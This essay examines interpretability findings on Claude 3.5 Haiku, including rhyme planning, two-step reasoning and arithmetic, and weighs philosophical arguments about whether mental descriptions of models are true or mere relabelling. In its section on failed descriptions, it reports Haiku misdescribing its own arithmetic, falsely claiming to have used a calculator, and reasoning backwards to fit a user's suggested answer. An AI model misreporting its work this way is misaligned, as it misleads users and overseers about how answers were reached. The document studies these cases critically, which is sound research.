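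A human-like description therefore guided a published experiment almost a year before the Haiku study. It also implied that planning should increase with model size, which Hanna and Ameisen later found in Qwen3. But it did not cover rhymes, and the later evidence on ordinary text is less favourable to it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested whether pre-cached features are the ones that make later tokens predictable in Gemma 2. At every distance up to five tokens ahead, pre-cached features contributed less than features that directly help with the next token. This supports breadcrumbs as the usual explanation.

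The two results are compatible if models prepare mainly when doing so helps with the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar held information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held much more about later ones. A couplet is closer to path-finding than most prose is, because the rhyme restricts which word can end the line. So results from ordinary text would have been a poor guide to how Haiku writes a poem.

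Even the location of the plan had a partial precedent. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which the line breaks between paragraphs held information about the topics of later paragraphs.

### Arguments that models could not plan, or need not

Kambhampati and colleagues make the best-known sceptical argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the problem is, whereas principled reasoning takes longer on harder problems. They conclude that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They propose using language models to suggest candidate plans for separate programs to verify.

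Kambhampati and colleagues' argument is about problems whose difficulty has no fixed limit, such as finding a long sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Choosing "rabbit" before writing seven words is a small problem, and a fixed amount of computation may be enough for it. Maar and colleagues reply similarly, accepting that the argument applies to planning inside the activations but pointing out that people also plan their speech despite a limited general ability to plan, and that fairly simple programs had already produced passable verse. The rabbit circuit therefore refutes Kambhampati and colleagues only if "can't plan" covers every kind of preparation. Their argument also doesn't limit what a model can do by writing out its reasoning, since each extra token adds computation.

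*anticipation in llms*, a LessWrong post about GPT-3 and GPT-4, includes an example of rhyme. In a GPT-3 poem about an angry turtle, the last two lines end in "true" and "you", and the final line is "If you take the time, he'll be friends with you". Few rhymes for "true" other than "you" follow naturally from "with", so it looks as though the model had the ending in mind.

The post then explains how a model could rhyme without anticipating the rhyme. In the poems a model learns from, lines that follow a line ending in "true" often end in "you", so they often contain words that tend to come before "you". A model could learn to favour those words after "true" without representing the ending. Each of these words makes the next more likely, until "you" is the obvious way to finish. The post concludes that poetry gives no clear evidence of anticipation.

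Other tasks in the post seemed to be evidence against it. In one, GPT-4 had to order three functions (square, add 2 and multiply by 3) so that they turned 4 into 50. The right order is to square, multiply and then add. GPT-4 gave an order that produces 196, although it could correctly calculate that result when asked. It also couldn't reliably unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw". In both tasks a poor first word makes a correct answer impossible, so a writer who looked ahead would avoid it.

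The post thanks Adam Jermyn, who later co-authored the Haiku study, for comments, so at least one member of that team had encountered the question before. The post's explanation of the turtle poem also describes well what the Haiku experiments had to rule out. If word associations alone had led from "grab it" to "rabbit", there would have been no "rabbit" representation at the newline to suppress.

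Some readers of machine-written verse had concluded the opposite. After ChatGPT's release, one online commenter argued that it rhymed too well to be ending one line with any plausible word and only looking for a rhyme at the end of the next. The commenter wrote that it was almost certainly doing some planning, and that detecting this would be a good test for interpretability research. Others had argued similarly about GPT-3 based on how it chose between "a" and "an", a choice that Hanna and Ameisen later traced in Qwen3.

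These comments are the closest thing to a dated prediction in the rhyme case. They used behaviour to support a claim about the model's internal process, mentioned rhyme specifically, and could have been wrong. But they were about other models and didn't specify a position, layer or kind of representation. The same commenter also thought that ChatGPT relied on a memorised stock of rhymes, since it failed on unfamiliar rhymes and puns. The general idea that models plan their rhymes therefore came first, but the specific claim that features for candidate words at the newline shape the next line came from the graph.

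### The two-step hypothesis

For two-step questions, it is much clearer that the mental description came first. Yang and colleagues stated the hypothesis and tested it in February 2024, thirteen months before Anthropic published the Dallas graph. They started from the human ability to infer a conclusion from two premises, and tested each step separately to see how far a model does something similar.

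They also explained why the question matters. Correcting one of the component facts should update the combined answer if the model infers it, but will leave it out of date if the model stores the combined fact separately. Earlier studies had found that such corrections often fail to carry through, which was already a reason to doubt that models always work in two steps.

The mental description of multi-step reasoning was a hypothesis that guided the search for a mechanism. Yang and colleagues asked how often the two steps occur without predicting the answer, and their moderate results for the second step show that the description had some chance of being wrong. Lindsey and colleagues used better tools to study an existing question in a new model: whether Haiku really goes through the intermediate step of Texas or takes a shortcut.

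The human comparison may deserve less credit for this success than it seems to. The question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so its wording already includes both steps. An engineer who thought of the model only as a device for evaluating functions would also look for the intermediate value. The instruction to write a couplet, however, doesn't require a writer to choose the last word first. That idea comes from thinking about how a sensible poet would work.

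### Descriptions that failed

Some human-like descriptions have failed to match the mechanism, so they are not all too vague to be wrong. Several of the clearest examples come from the Haiku study itself.

After Haiku answered that 36 + 59 is 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Their graph for the answer 95 in that conversation showed the same two pathways as when Haiku was given the sum on its own. One estimates a total near 92, and the other looks up the last digit, 5.

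Anthropic had considered the school method as a possible mechanism, along with a memorised table of whole sums, so the test was fair, and its results went against the school method. The explanation probably differs from the mechanism because Haiku learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, while training separately shaped how it adds.

Haiku did add the two numbers, and like many people it used a memorised table for single digits. Someone who took the intentional stance and treated it as a competent adder would have correctly predicted "95" without any view about carrying. Only the claim about the intermediate steps was false. People make the same kind of claim when they say that a model planned a rhyme or reasoned through Texas.

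The cosine example is harder to classify. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say the model seems to have guessed, but they can't exclude some computation that their method misses. Haiku might, for instance, favour values near 1 or −1, which are the most common cosines of random numbers.

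In another version, the prompt included an answer of 4 that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. Haiku's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 made Haiku less likely to report 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku changed its written reasoning to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Haiku computed the square root of 64 and reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

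"It calculated the cosine" was therefore false, at least as far as the graph could show. The researchers replaced it with other mental descriptions. They call the model's guess "bullshitting", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for truth, and its working backwards from 4 "motivated reasoning". They acknowledge that they had a clear guess about the result before they analysed these prompts, so motivated reasoning was a hypothesis that guided the search. It passed a reasonable test when they varied the hint. The case is stronger evidence against trusting a model's account of its own steps than against mental descriptions in general.

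Forethought was the wrong description of what Haiku did on another prompt, although a reader would naturally infer it from the answer. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words and asked Haiku to put the letters together. Haiku wrote "BOMB". In the graph, separate paths each promoted a piece of that output, and nothing combined them into a representation of the whole word beforehand. Haiku had about a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH" instead, as one would expect if it never represented the whole word. It improvised the answer, much as the researchers had expected it to improvise rhymes.

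The same tools, applied to the same model, found planning in one case and none in another. This supports the rhyme result, since tools that found planning in every case would provide little evidence of it.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a finding like the rabbit circuit should change someone's mind. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. Suppose that someone initially gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that Haiku plans its rhymes and 0.7 to improvisation. The evidence is a feature for the rhyme word, active at the newline, whose suppression changes both the ending and the words before it. Suppose this has a probability of 0.5 if Haiku plans, because the tools miss many features, and 0.05 if it improvises, because an intervention may occasionally mislead. The probability of planning after seeing the evidence is then

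(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 0.81

The evidence is ten times as likely under planning as under improvisation, which is enough to make a sceptic fairly confident of planning. Someone who started with a probability of 0.7 for planning would end at about 0.96. The researchers' surprise is a reason to keep the 0.05 low, since people who expect improvisation are less likely to see planning where there is none, but it does not add a separate factor.

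This calculation assumes that the researchers looked at one poem and reported whatever they found. If they had looked at several and published one that worked, the evidence would be that at least one poem worked, which is more likely to happen by chance. With n independent poems, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.5ⁿ under planning and 1 − 0.95ⁿ under improvisation.

| Poems tried | Chance of at least one success if Haiku plans | Chance if it improvises | Probability of planning afterwards |
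|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 25 | almost 1 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

After enough attempts, a single success would barely change a sceptic's view. Reporting the failures too would solve this problem. If exactly five of ten poems showed the evidence, that result would be about 4,000 times as likely under planning as under improvisation.

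Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, which makes it hard to dismiss the carrot couplet as a lucky pick. But the factor of 4,000 would overstate the strength of this evidence. Finding such features is weaker evidence than also showing what they do, and the poems aren't independent tests, because a flaw in the transcoder could produce the same false sign in all of them.

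Selection is a bigger problem for estimating how often human-like descriptions of a model match its mechanisms. The published case studies can't provide that rate, because the researchers chose them from the minority of prompts on which their graphs gave a satisfying account. A mechanism that resembles something people do is probably also easier to recognise and label than an unfamiliar one.

The calculation also compares planning only with improvisation. It doesn't compare "Haiku planned to end on 'rabbit'" with the plainer sentence "An early representation of 'rabbit' caused the ending and shaped the words before it." If the two sentences mean the same thing, the evidence has a probability of 0.5 under both, and no result can favour one over the other. If the mental sentence means more, for example that Haiku had already ruled out "habit", it can't be more probable than the plainer sentence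 it includes, and the extra claim needs its own test. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo that people who argue over whether models "understand" fundamentally want to ask about mechanism. On that view, the rabbit experiment answered their question but didn't settle whether to describe the mechanism in mental terms.

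## The argument that a matching mechanism shows the mental description to be true

If the right kind of mechanism makes a mental description true, then finding the "rabbit" features settles whether Haiku planned its rhyme. This is the vindication argument, and it has three premises:

1. To say that a model planned a word or reasoned through a middle step is to say that one of its internal states represented that word or step and guided what it wrote.
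2. Circuit analysis has found states with this content and this role.
3. Having such a state is what makes the description true.

It follows that Haiku planned to end its line on "rabbit" and that it reasoned with Texas as an intermediate step. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes the same pattern in research on whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as believing that it is raining. A researcher lists the functions that common sense assigns to an attitude, looks for an internal state that performs them, and concludes that the model has the attitude if there is such a state. David Chalmers sets out the wider programme in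 *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where interpretability means explaining a system to theorists rather than to its users.

### Plans and forecasts

The premise about meaning leaves out the difference between beliefs and intentions. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, explained it in a 2026 interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while an intention is supposed to make the world fit it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief on finding the fridge empty, but someone who intends there to be beer in the fridge should go and get some.

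A "rabbit" state at the newline could therefore be a forecast that the line will end in "rabbit" or a plan to end it with that word. The distinction is hard to draw in a language model, because it learns by predicting text and its predictions become the text. But a plan shapes the rest of the line, whereas a forecast mostly follows from it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "a powerful" instead of "like a starving" before the final word, which fits a plan better.

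Ward (2026) argues that a state that shapes what a system does counts as a representation when it helps explain how the system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions. Haiku's planned words meet this standard fairly well. When researchers injected "green" or "rabbit" into other poems, the model usually ended its line with that word, and in the published examples it led up to the word differently each time.

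Williams sees a complication in how the state came to have this role. Many philosophers think that the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts to survive. In its initial training, a language model predicts text that people wrote and writes nothing itself. Training may therefore have favoured the "rabbit" state because it improves predictions, and its influence on the model's own writing may be a side effect. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output could favour that influence directly. Nobody has shown which kind of training produced Haiku's rhyme plans. The answer matters only to people who think that a state's history determines its function. On a thinner view, a state's function is whatever it does in the system now, so the "rabbit" state has the required function.

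The model's internal state representing Texas is more like a belief. If a model answered "Sacramento" because it represented Dallas as being in California, it would be mistaken about geography.

### Separable, meaningful and causally active states

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) sets out what a neural network would have to contain for ordinary talk of beliefs to be true of it. Beliefs must be functionally discrete, so that a system can gain or lose one while the others stay the same. They must be semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content, such as that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They must also be causally active, producing other beliefs and behaviour.

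In one of their examples, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train. Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, which he could infer from either belief. According to common sense, there is a fact about which belief led him to this conclusion, and the other may have played no part.

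Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge whether 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" were true. It learned all 16 and also correctly judged a few it had never seen, such as "Cats have legs". But each judgement drew on many of the same weights, and no part of the network stood for "Dogs have fur" in particular, so it made no sense to ask whether that belief had contributed to a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

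They conceded that such networks might contain a hidden code that was functionally discrete, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They left it to critics to show that such a code was likely. Features look like one, since many of them respond to a single recognisable concept.

Causal activity is the criterion that features meet best. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the line, and swapping Texas for California changed the answer. Interventions can also address the kind of question that Ramsey and colleagues asked about Clouseau. Haiku has both a path through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas, and the swap shows that the path through Texas can determine the answer. In some models, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the newline but could not change it by intervening there. Those models are more like Clouseau with a belief he has but does not use.

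The evidence that features are discrete is weaker. Suppressing the Dallas features left "say a capital" almost unchanged, as expected if the two are separate. But training pushes a transcoder to break activations into separate pieces, so some of the separateness comes from the tool. The selective effects in Haiku itself are better evidence, though they are effects of feature groups that the researchers assembled by hand.

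Meaning is the hardest condition to assess. The "rabbit" feature stands for a concept, while a belief or plan has a whole proposition as its content. The feature alone doesn't specify that the line will end in "rabbit"; that depends on where the feature is active and how later layers use it. Tsvetkov, in a thesis on interpreting neural networks in terms of beliefs and desires, warns of an explosion of possible interpretations. The state at the newline could mean "end on this word", "mention a rabbit soon" or just "rabbit", and the experiments narrow the possibilities but leave more than one.

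Links between features might represent whole propositions. Ramsey and colleagues allow that where units stand for properties, a strong positive connection between two units might represent that if the first property is present, so is the second. The link from Dallas to Texas in the attribution graph may be an example, although it belongs to the stand-in model rather than the language model itself.

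They also argued that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network's activations change with every input. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, similarly distinguishes content stored in a network's weights from content in the activations passing through it. The objection doesn't apply to a rhyme plan, which has to last for only one line, or to reasoning through Texas, which is also brief. A lasting belief that Dallas is in Texas would have to be in the weights, and the Haiku experiments don't show that this fact can be separated from others there. To show that, researchers would have to remove it and check that the model's other knowledge of Dallas and Texas survived. Vindication therefore works better for planning and reasoning than for belief.

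### What makes a state a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any state between a network's input and its output a representation. Ramsey complained that this usage reduces the representational theory of mind to a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the complaint and proposes four conditions. On this proposal, a state is a genuine representation if it carries information about something, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

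Yetman measures the information as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose that a model ends its line on "rabbit" or "habit" equally often, so that H(X) is 1 bit. If the newline state predicts either ending correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the state carries about 0.53 bits of information. A probe could find those 0.53 bits in a model that never used them, which is why Yetman needs the other conditions.

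The Texas representation meets all four conditions reasonably well, at least for the small set of questions in which researchers have swapped it for another. Yetman restricts the conditions to states that are supposed to fit the world, so a planned word needs a separate account, such as Ward's. Yetman also takes no position on whether any of these representations are beliefs or concepts. Meeting the conditions shows that a model uses representations to process information, which is not enough to support the vindication argument.

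### The objection that internal evidence is too fragile

Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model can show which attitude a state is. Their main example is belief. Some researchers have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and taken the resulting direction in the activations as a sign of what the model believes. At least one such probe failed when other researchers tested it on negated statements. A probe might also have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth in the training examples, such as being widely believed by experts.

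Even a perfect truth probe couldn't easily tell believing from accepting. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what someone accepts can change with the practical stakes. We tell them apart by varying the evidence and the stakes and watching what the person does. Friedman and Duede want researchers to do the same with models by changing the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the training. They borrow an analogy from neuroscience, in which nobody could infer the existence of flight from an ostrich feather alone.

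This objection is stronger against probes than against the work on rhyme, where each intervention produces a line of verse, which is behaviour. But the range of behaviour is narrow, since researchers have examined only one couplet in detail and injected words into 25 poems. They could widen it by asking Haiku for a second line that doesn't rhyme. If the "rabbit" features at the newline are part of a rhyme plan, they should weaken or disappear, and if they only set a topic, they should stay. Researchers could also ask for a rhyming line that mentions no animals and check whether "habit" replaces "rabbit" before the line begins.

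Behaviour can't replace the internal evidence. Friedman and Duede suggest that researchers could answer many practical questions about models while largely setting aside whether models have anything like beliefs. That may be right for deciding whether to deploy a model, but it wouldn't help here, because a planned couplet and an improvised one can be word for word the same, and Haiku gets "95" without carrying the 1. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They compare a model's moves on grids of varying size with the best possible moves, and also analyse what the model represents internally. They did this because they found no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

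### Inner structure or reliable behaviour

Suppose that circuit analysis has found a state that represents "rabbit" and guides the line. Realists about mental states, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that inner structure of this kind decides whether Haiku planned. Fodor's standard was demanding, because he and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought requires representations built out of parts, much as sentences are built out of words. They pointed out that mental abilities come in related groups, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

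For Fodor, vindicating the mental description would require the model to have a state for "rabbit" or Texas that it can reuse in other combinations. The France-to-China swap of Gurnee and colleagues is some evidence of such a state, because it carried over to several kinds of question, but most swaps like it failed at normal strength. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained also couldn't combine two invented facts about the same person without writing out the intermediate step. If both facts had shared a reusable state for that person, combining them should have been easy.

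Dennett's standard is a reliable pattern in behaviour, so Haiku could have planned its rhyme even if nobody had found the features. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) spell out this standard in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. Attributing a belief or intention explains behaviour well if the explanation is simpler than its rivals and accurate enough across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is no simpler than citing gravity, and it predicts less. Explaining a purchase of coffee through cell biology would be far more complicated than saying that the person wanted coffee, and the extra accuracy would be too small to justify the complexity.

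By this standard, a record of successful predictions would vindicate the mental description. Someone who assumes that Haiku plans should be better at guessing the middle of its second lines than someone who assumes that it improvises. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test comes close to measuring this, because it checks whether the middle of a line reveals the coming rhyme, but they ran it only on open models. A circuit can help Dennett's observer predict what the model would do in new circumstances, but it doesn't make the description true. Dennett can therefore reject the third premise and still accept the conclusion.

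The two standards call for different evidence, so Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act as separate questions. Friedman and Duede quote them as finding the realist's route easier for language models because "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Researchers can read every number in a model they control, but the realist needs to know what the numbers represent, and an inexact stand-in model gives far from perfect access to that.

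Philosophers disagree about which standard is right, but a reader can weigh the evidence without choosing one. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some probability should treat behaviour that it explains well as some evidence of beliefs and intentions. Someone who gives realism some probability can likewise treat a matching circuit as some evidence. Haiku's couplet provides a little evidence of each kind, since the line reads as if someone had planned it and an early state helped produce it.

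### Reading the findings as understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the fullest recent case that findings like these show understanding. They start from the idea, common in work on human knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then describe three tiers of understanding, each depending on a different kind of mechanism.

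Conceptual understanding requires a feature that connects the many forms in which one thing appears. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to text about the bridge in several languages, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures. Because a feature could respond to the bridge without representing it, Beckmann and Queloz also require the feature to play a causal role. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

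State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features that capture facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and that update when those facts change. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts. Some networks seem to acquire one abruptly, in a process called grokking. The network mostly memorises its training examples for a long time, then starts to get new ones right, typically while becoming simpler internally.

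The "rabbit" feature fits the conceptual tier, and the link from Dallas to Texas fits the state-of-the-world tier. Two-step reasoning would reach the principled tier if a model had one circuit that could combine any two facts it knew. The results of Yang and colleagues make this unlikely for the models they tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year, which looks more like the work of several separate mechanisms than of one general circuit.

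Beckmann and Queloz would expect a patchwork, because they hold that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude heuristics in the same model, and that models differ from people in this respect. The Dallas prompt is a good example of this mix. Their view is more plausible because it attributes understanding to particular mechanisms and doesn't require the whole model to work that way.

The argument depends largely on what understanding is assumed to be. If it consists in grasping connections, then finding those connections inside a model is strong evidence that the model understands. Someone who thinks that understanding also requires contact with the world, or conscious experience, could accept all of the evidence and still reject the conclusion, and further work on circuits wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

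### A planned word compared with an intention

People who say that Haiku planned its rhyme may mean that it intended to write "rabbit". The standard account of intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises his view that an intention leads a person to look for means to an end, rule out conflicting intentions, and keep track of whether the attempt is succeeding. Williams draws on Bratman to list five marks of intention and compares them with the rabbit circuit.

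| Mark of intention | In a person | In Haiku's couplet |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Aims to change the world, not describe it | "Rabbit" affects the words that follow |
| Distance in time | Can concern next summer | Seven words ahead |
| Abstraction | Can leave the details open | Rhyme-sound features leave the word open |
| Planning | Leads to a choice of means | "Rabbit" promotes "like a" |
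| Commitment | Settles on one option and sticks to it | "Habit" is active alongside "rabbit" |

Williams calls the overall result mixed, with fairly strong evidence for planning and the weakest evidence for commitment. A person can want to visit both Denmark and Thailand but can't sensibly intend to be in both on the same day. But Haiku had several candidate words active at once, and each seemed to influence what it wrote. Williams suspects that this is generally true of current models, and that leaning towards an outcome is usually good enough for them.

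Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives open. We often choose a Plan A partly because it would let us switch to an attractive Plan B, so a second option can influence what we do without weakening our commitment to the first. This is a fair point about people, but someone with a Plan B has still settled on Plan A. To apply the point to Haiku, researchers would have to show that "rabbit" was the settled choice and "habit" the fallback. They could measure whether "habit" loses its influence as the line goes on. They could also test how stable the choice of "rabbit" is by forcing an awkward word after "His hunger was" and seeing whether Haiku still reaches "rabbit" another way or ends the line with a different word.

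The larger Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen steered to a new rhyme have even less of what Bratman describes. They had something like an end, but showed no clear choice of means to reach it.

The lines with "green" injected are a harder case. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The planned word fits naturally at the end of the line because "meadow" and "verdant" lead up to it. This would be a complete success if a plan were only a representation that brings about its own content. But the line was supposed to rhyme, and the last word is normally chosen for that purpose. Someone who meant to rhyme with "light" and was about to write "green" would usually notice the problem and choose another word.

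This may mean that the rhyme sound helps to select candidate words at the newline and that nothing checks the choice afterwards. Haiku would then have the means-end part of an intention without the screening or the tracking of success. Alternatively, Haiku may have a check that normally works but failed here because the researchers inserted "green" from outside, possibly too strongly for any later step to override. Someone might likewise carry out a hypnotist's suggestion skilfully and against their own purposes, and we wouldn't conclude that they never have intentions. An attribution graph for the word "green" in that line would help to decide between these explanations. If there is a check, features for the "-ight" sound should make "green" less likely at the last position, even if other features outweigh them.

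Whether a state with only some of these marks is a plan depends partly on how much error we tolerate in our ordinary idea of a plan. Ramsey and colleagues note that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, yet nobody concludes that the planets he studied don't exist. People did conclude that phlogiston doesn't exist, because nothing in the new chemistry was similar enough to it. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart and say it takes judgement. Haiku's "rabbit" state seems closer to the case of the planets. It represents a later word, helps produce that word and shapes the words before it, which is most of what people mean when they say that a writer planned a rhyme. This doesn't yet support the stronger claim that Haiku had made up its mind.

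In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions* (abstract on PhilPeople), Williams and five co-authors discuss whether generative models could be artists. They distinguish three kinds of intention that an artist might need and argue that all three may arise in at least some models.

### Wanting and experiencing

Even a full intention to write "rabbit" wouldn't show that Haiku wanted to write it. As the *Primer* notes, people intend to exercise without wanting to. Friedman and Duede list signs of desire from the philosophical literature. A system that desires something tends to take pleasure when it seems to be coming about, to believe that it is good, and to have its attention drawn to anything relevant to it. The rhyme experiments didn't test for any of these signs. They found a state that makes a word more likely, and a state can do that whether or not the model cares which word it writes.

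The rhyme and Dallas experiments provide even less evidence of consciousness. Williams separates what a mental state does from what it is like to be in it, and the experiments concern only what states do. Yetman's examples of representations include cognitive maps and parse trees, which people use without being aware of them. Lederman and Mahowald's argument for attributing intentions doesn't depend on consciousness either, because interpretationists attribute attitudes from behaviour alone.

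Experiments on introspection come somewhat closer to the question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic injected representations of known concepts into models' activations and measured the effect on what the models reported about their own states. In some conditions, the models detected an injected concept and correctly named it. This is evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal states, but it falls well short of showing that the model experiences them. A model could also plan a rhyme without being able to report on its internal states, just as most people speak without being able to report how they chose the next word.

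## The argument that mental words only rename the mechanism

Someone could accept every experiment on the carrot couplet and still think that the sentence "Haiku planned its rhyme" adds nothing to a description of the circuit. This is the relabelling argument, and it has three premises:

1. Whatever "Haiku planned its rhyme" predicts about the model's output, the circuit already predicts.
2. Researchers chose the feature labels and defined "planning" in causal terms, so the agreement between description and circuit is built in.
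3. A mental description has content of its own only if it predicts something that the mechanism doesn't, or if its agreement with the mechanism is a real discovery.

If all three are true, "planned" is only another name for what the circuit does. Supporters of the vindication argument take the match between words and mechanism as evidence for the mental description, but supporters of the relabelling argument think it proves little, because researchers chose the words to fit the mechanism.

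The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this complaint as early as 1976, when he criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that the parts deserved them. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and proposed replacing them with meaningless ones, such as G0034, to see whether anyone would still believe that the program understood anything. According to Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* (2026), the phrase came back into use in 2025 and 2026 through Melanie Mitchell's writing on reasoning models.

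### Mental words as shorthand

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) takes a more tolerant view. When people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, or that a mail server won't talk to the network, he regards this as useful shorthand for processes whose details they don't know or care about. The shorthand does no harm, because nobody treats the phone or the server as if it had a mind. But language models behave so much like people that users can forget they are using shorthand, so he advises everyone to keep reminding themselves how these systems work.

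Shanahan's main example is a simple question-answering program named BOT, which states that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model inside BOT only predicts which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that this is different from knowing a fact, though someone might casually say that BOT knew where Burundi is. A model can predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that the model knows that twinkle twinkle little.

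More than two years before the Haiku study, Shanahan also considered a reply that resembles the vindication argument, namely that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve names such as "knowledge" and "belief". He answered that any such mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth, because the model by itself has nothing outside the text against which to check its words. This answer has some force against saying that Haiku believes Dallas is in Texas, but much less against saying that it planned a rhyme, because a rhyme plan concerns the model's own text, and the model takes each word it has written as input for the next.

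In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies that his earlier paper dismissed mental descriptions altogether, as some readers thought. He asks how people should use words such as "belief", and he thinks that word becomes more appropriate as developers build more sophisticated systems around a model. When he asks whether something "really" has a property, he means whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about the thing. "Planned" does fairly well by this standard. The "rabbit" features are a reason to keep the word for the carrot couplet, but the circuit behind "BOMB" is a reason to stop talking about forethought there.

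Shorthand is misleading when it is stronger than the evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* states that the method's explanations show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end its rhyme with "rabbit". The experiments support a weaker claim, because editing the explanation redirected the rhyme only about half the time.

### Why a prediction from the circuit is not enough

The argument that mental words add nothing because the circuit already predicts everything would also count against circuits. Anyone with Haiku's weights could compute its output exactly by doing the arithmetic, while the attribution graph only approximates it. If a description adds nothing whenever a more detailed one makes the same predictions, then the circuit only renames the arithmetic, which only renames the voltages in a chip. Few people who make the relabelling argument would accept this, because they think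 circuits explain something.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how biologists work with several levels of description. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism, and it is also the product of a smaller one, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is the one real mechanism, so researchers choose a level according to what they want to predict, explain or change, and they often need several. Philosophers call this explanatory pluralism. On this view, someone can defend the word "planned" by showing that it is more useful than a description of the circuit for some purpose, even if it doesn't predict better in every respect.

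Williams and colleagues still think mental words need scrutiny. They argue that interpretability researchers take several of their own concepts for granted, beginning with "feature". Researchers sometimes use the word for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and sometimes for what that direction stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content.

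This ambiguity matters for the couplet. When Lindsey and colleagues suppress "the rabbit feature", they change a vehicle. To say that Haiku planned to write "rabbit", one must also claim that the vehicle has a particular content, the word or the animal. Using "the rabbit feature" for both vehicle and content makes the second claim seem to follow from the first. The relabelling charge is right about this gap, which researchers have to fill with evidence about what the feature responds to and how the model uses it.

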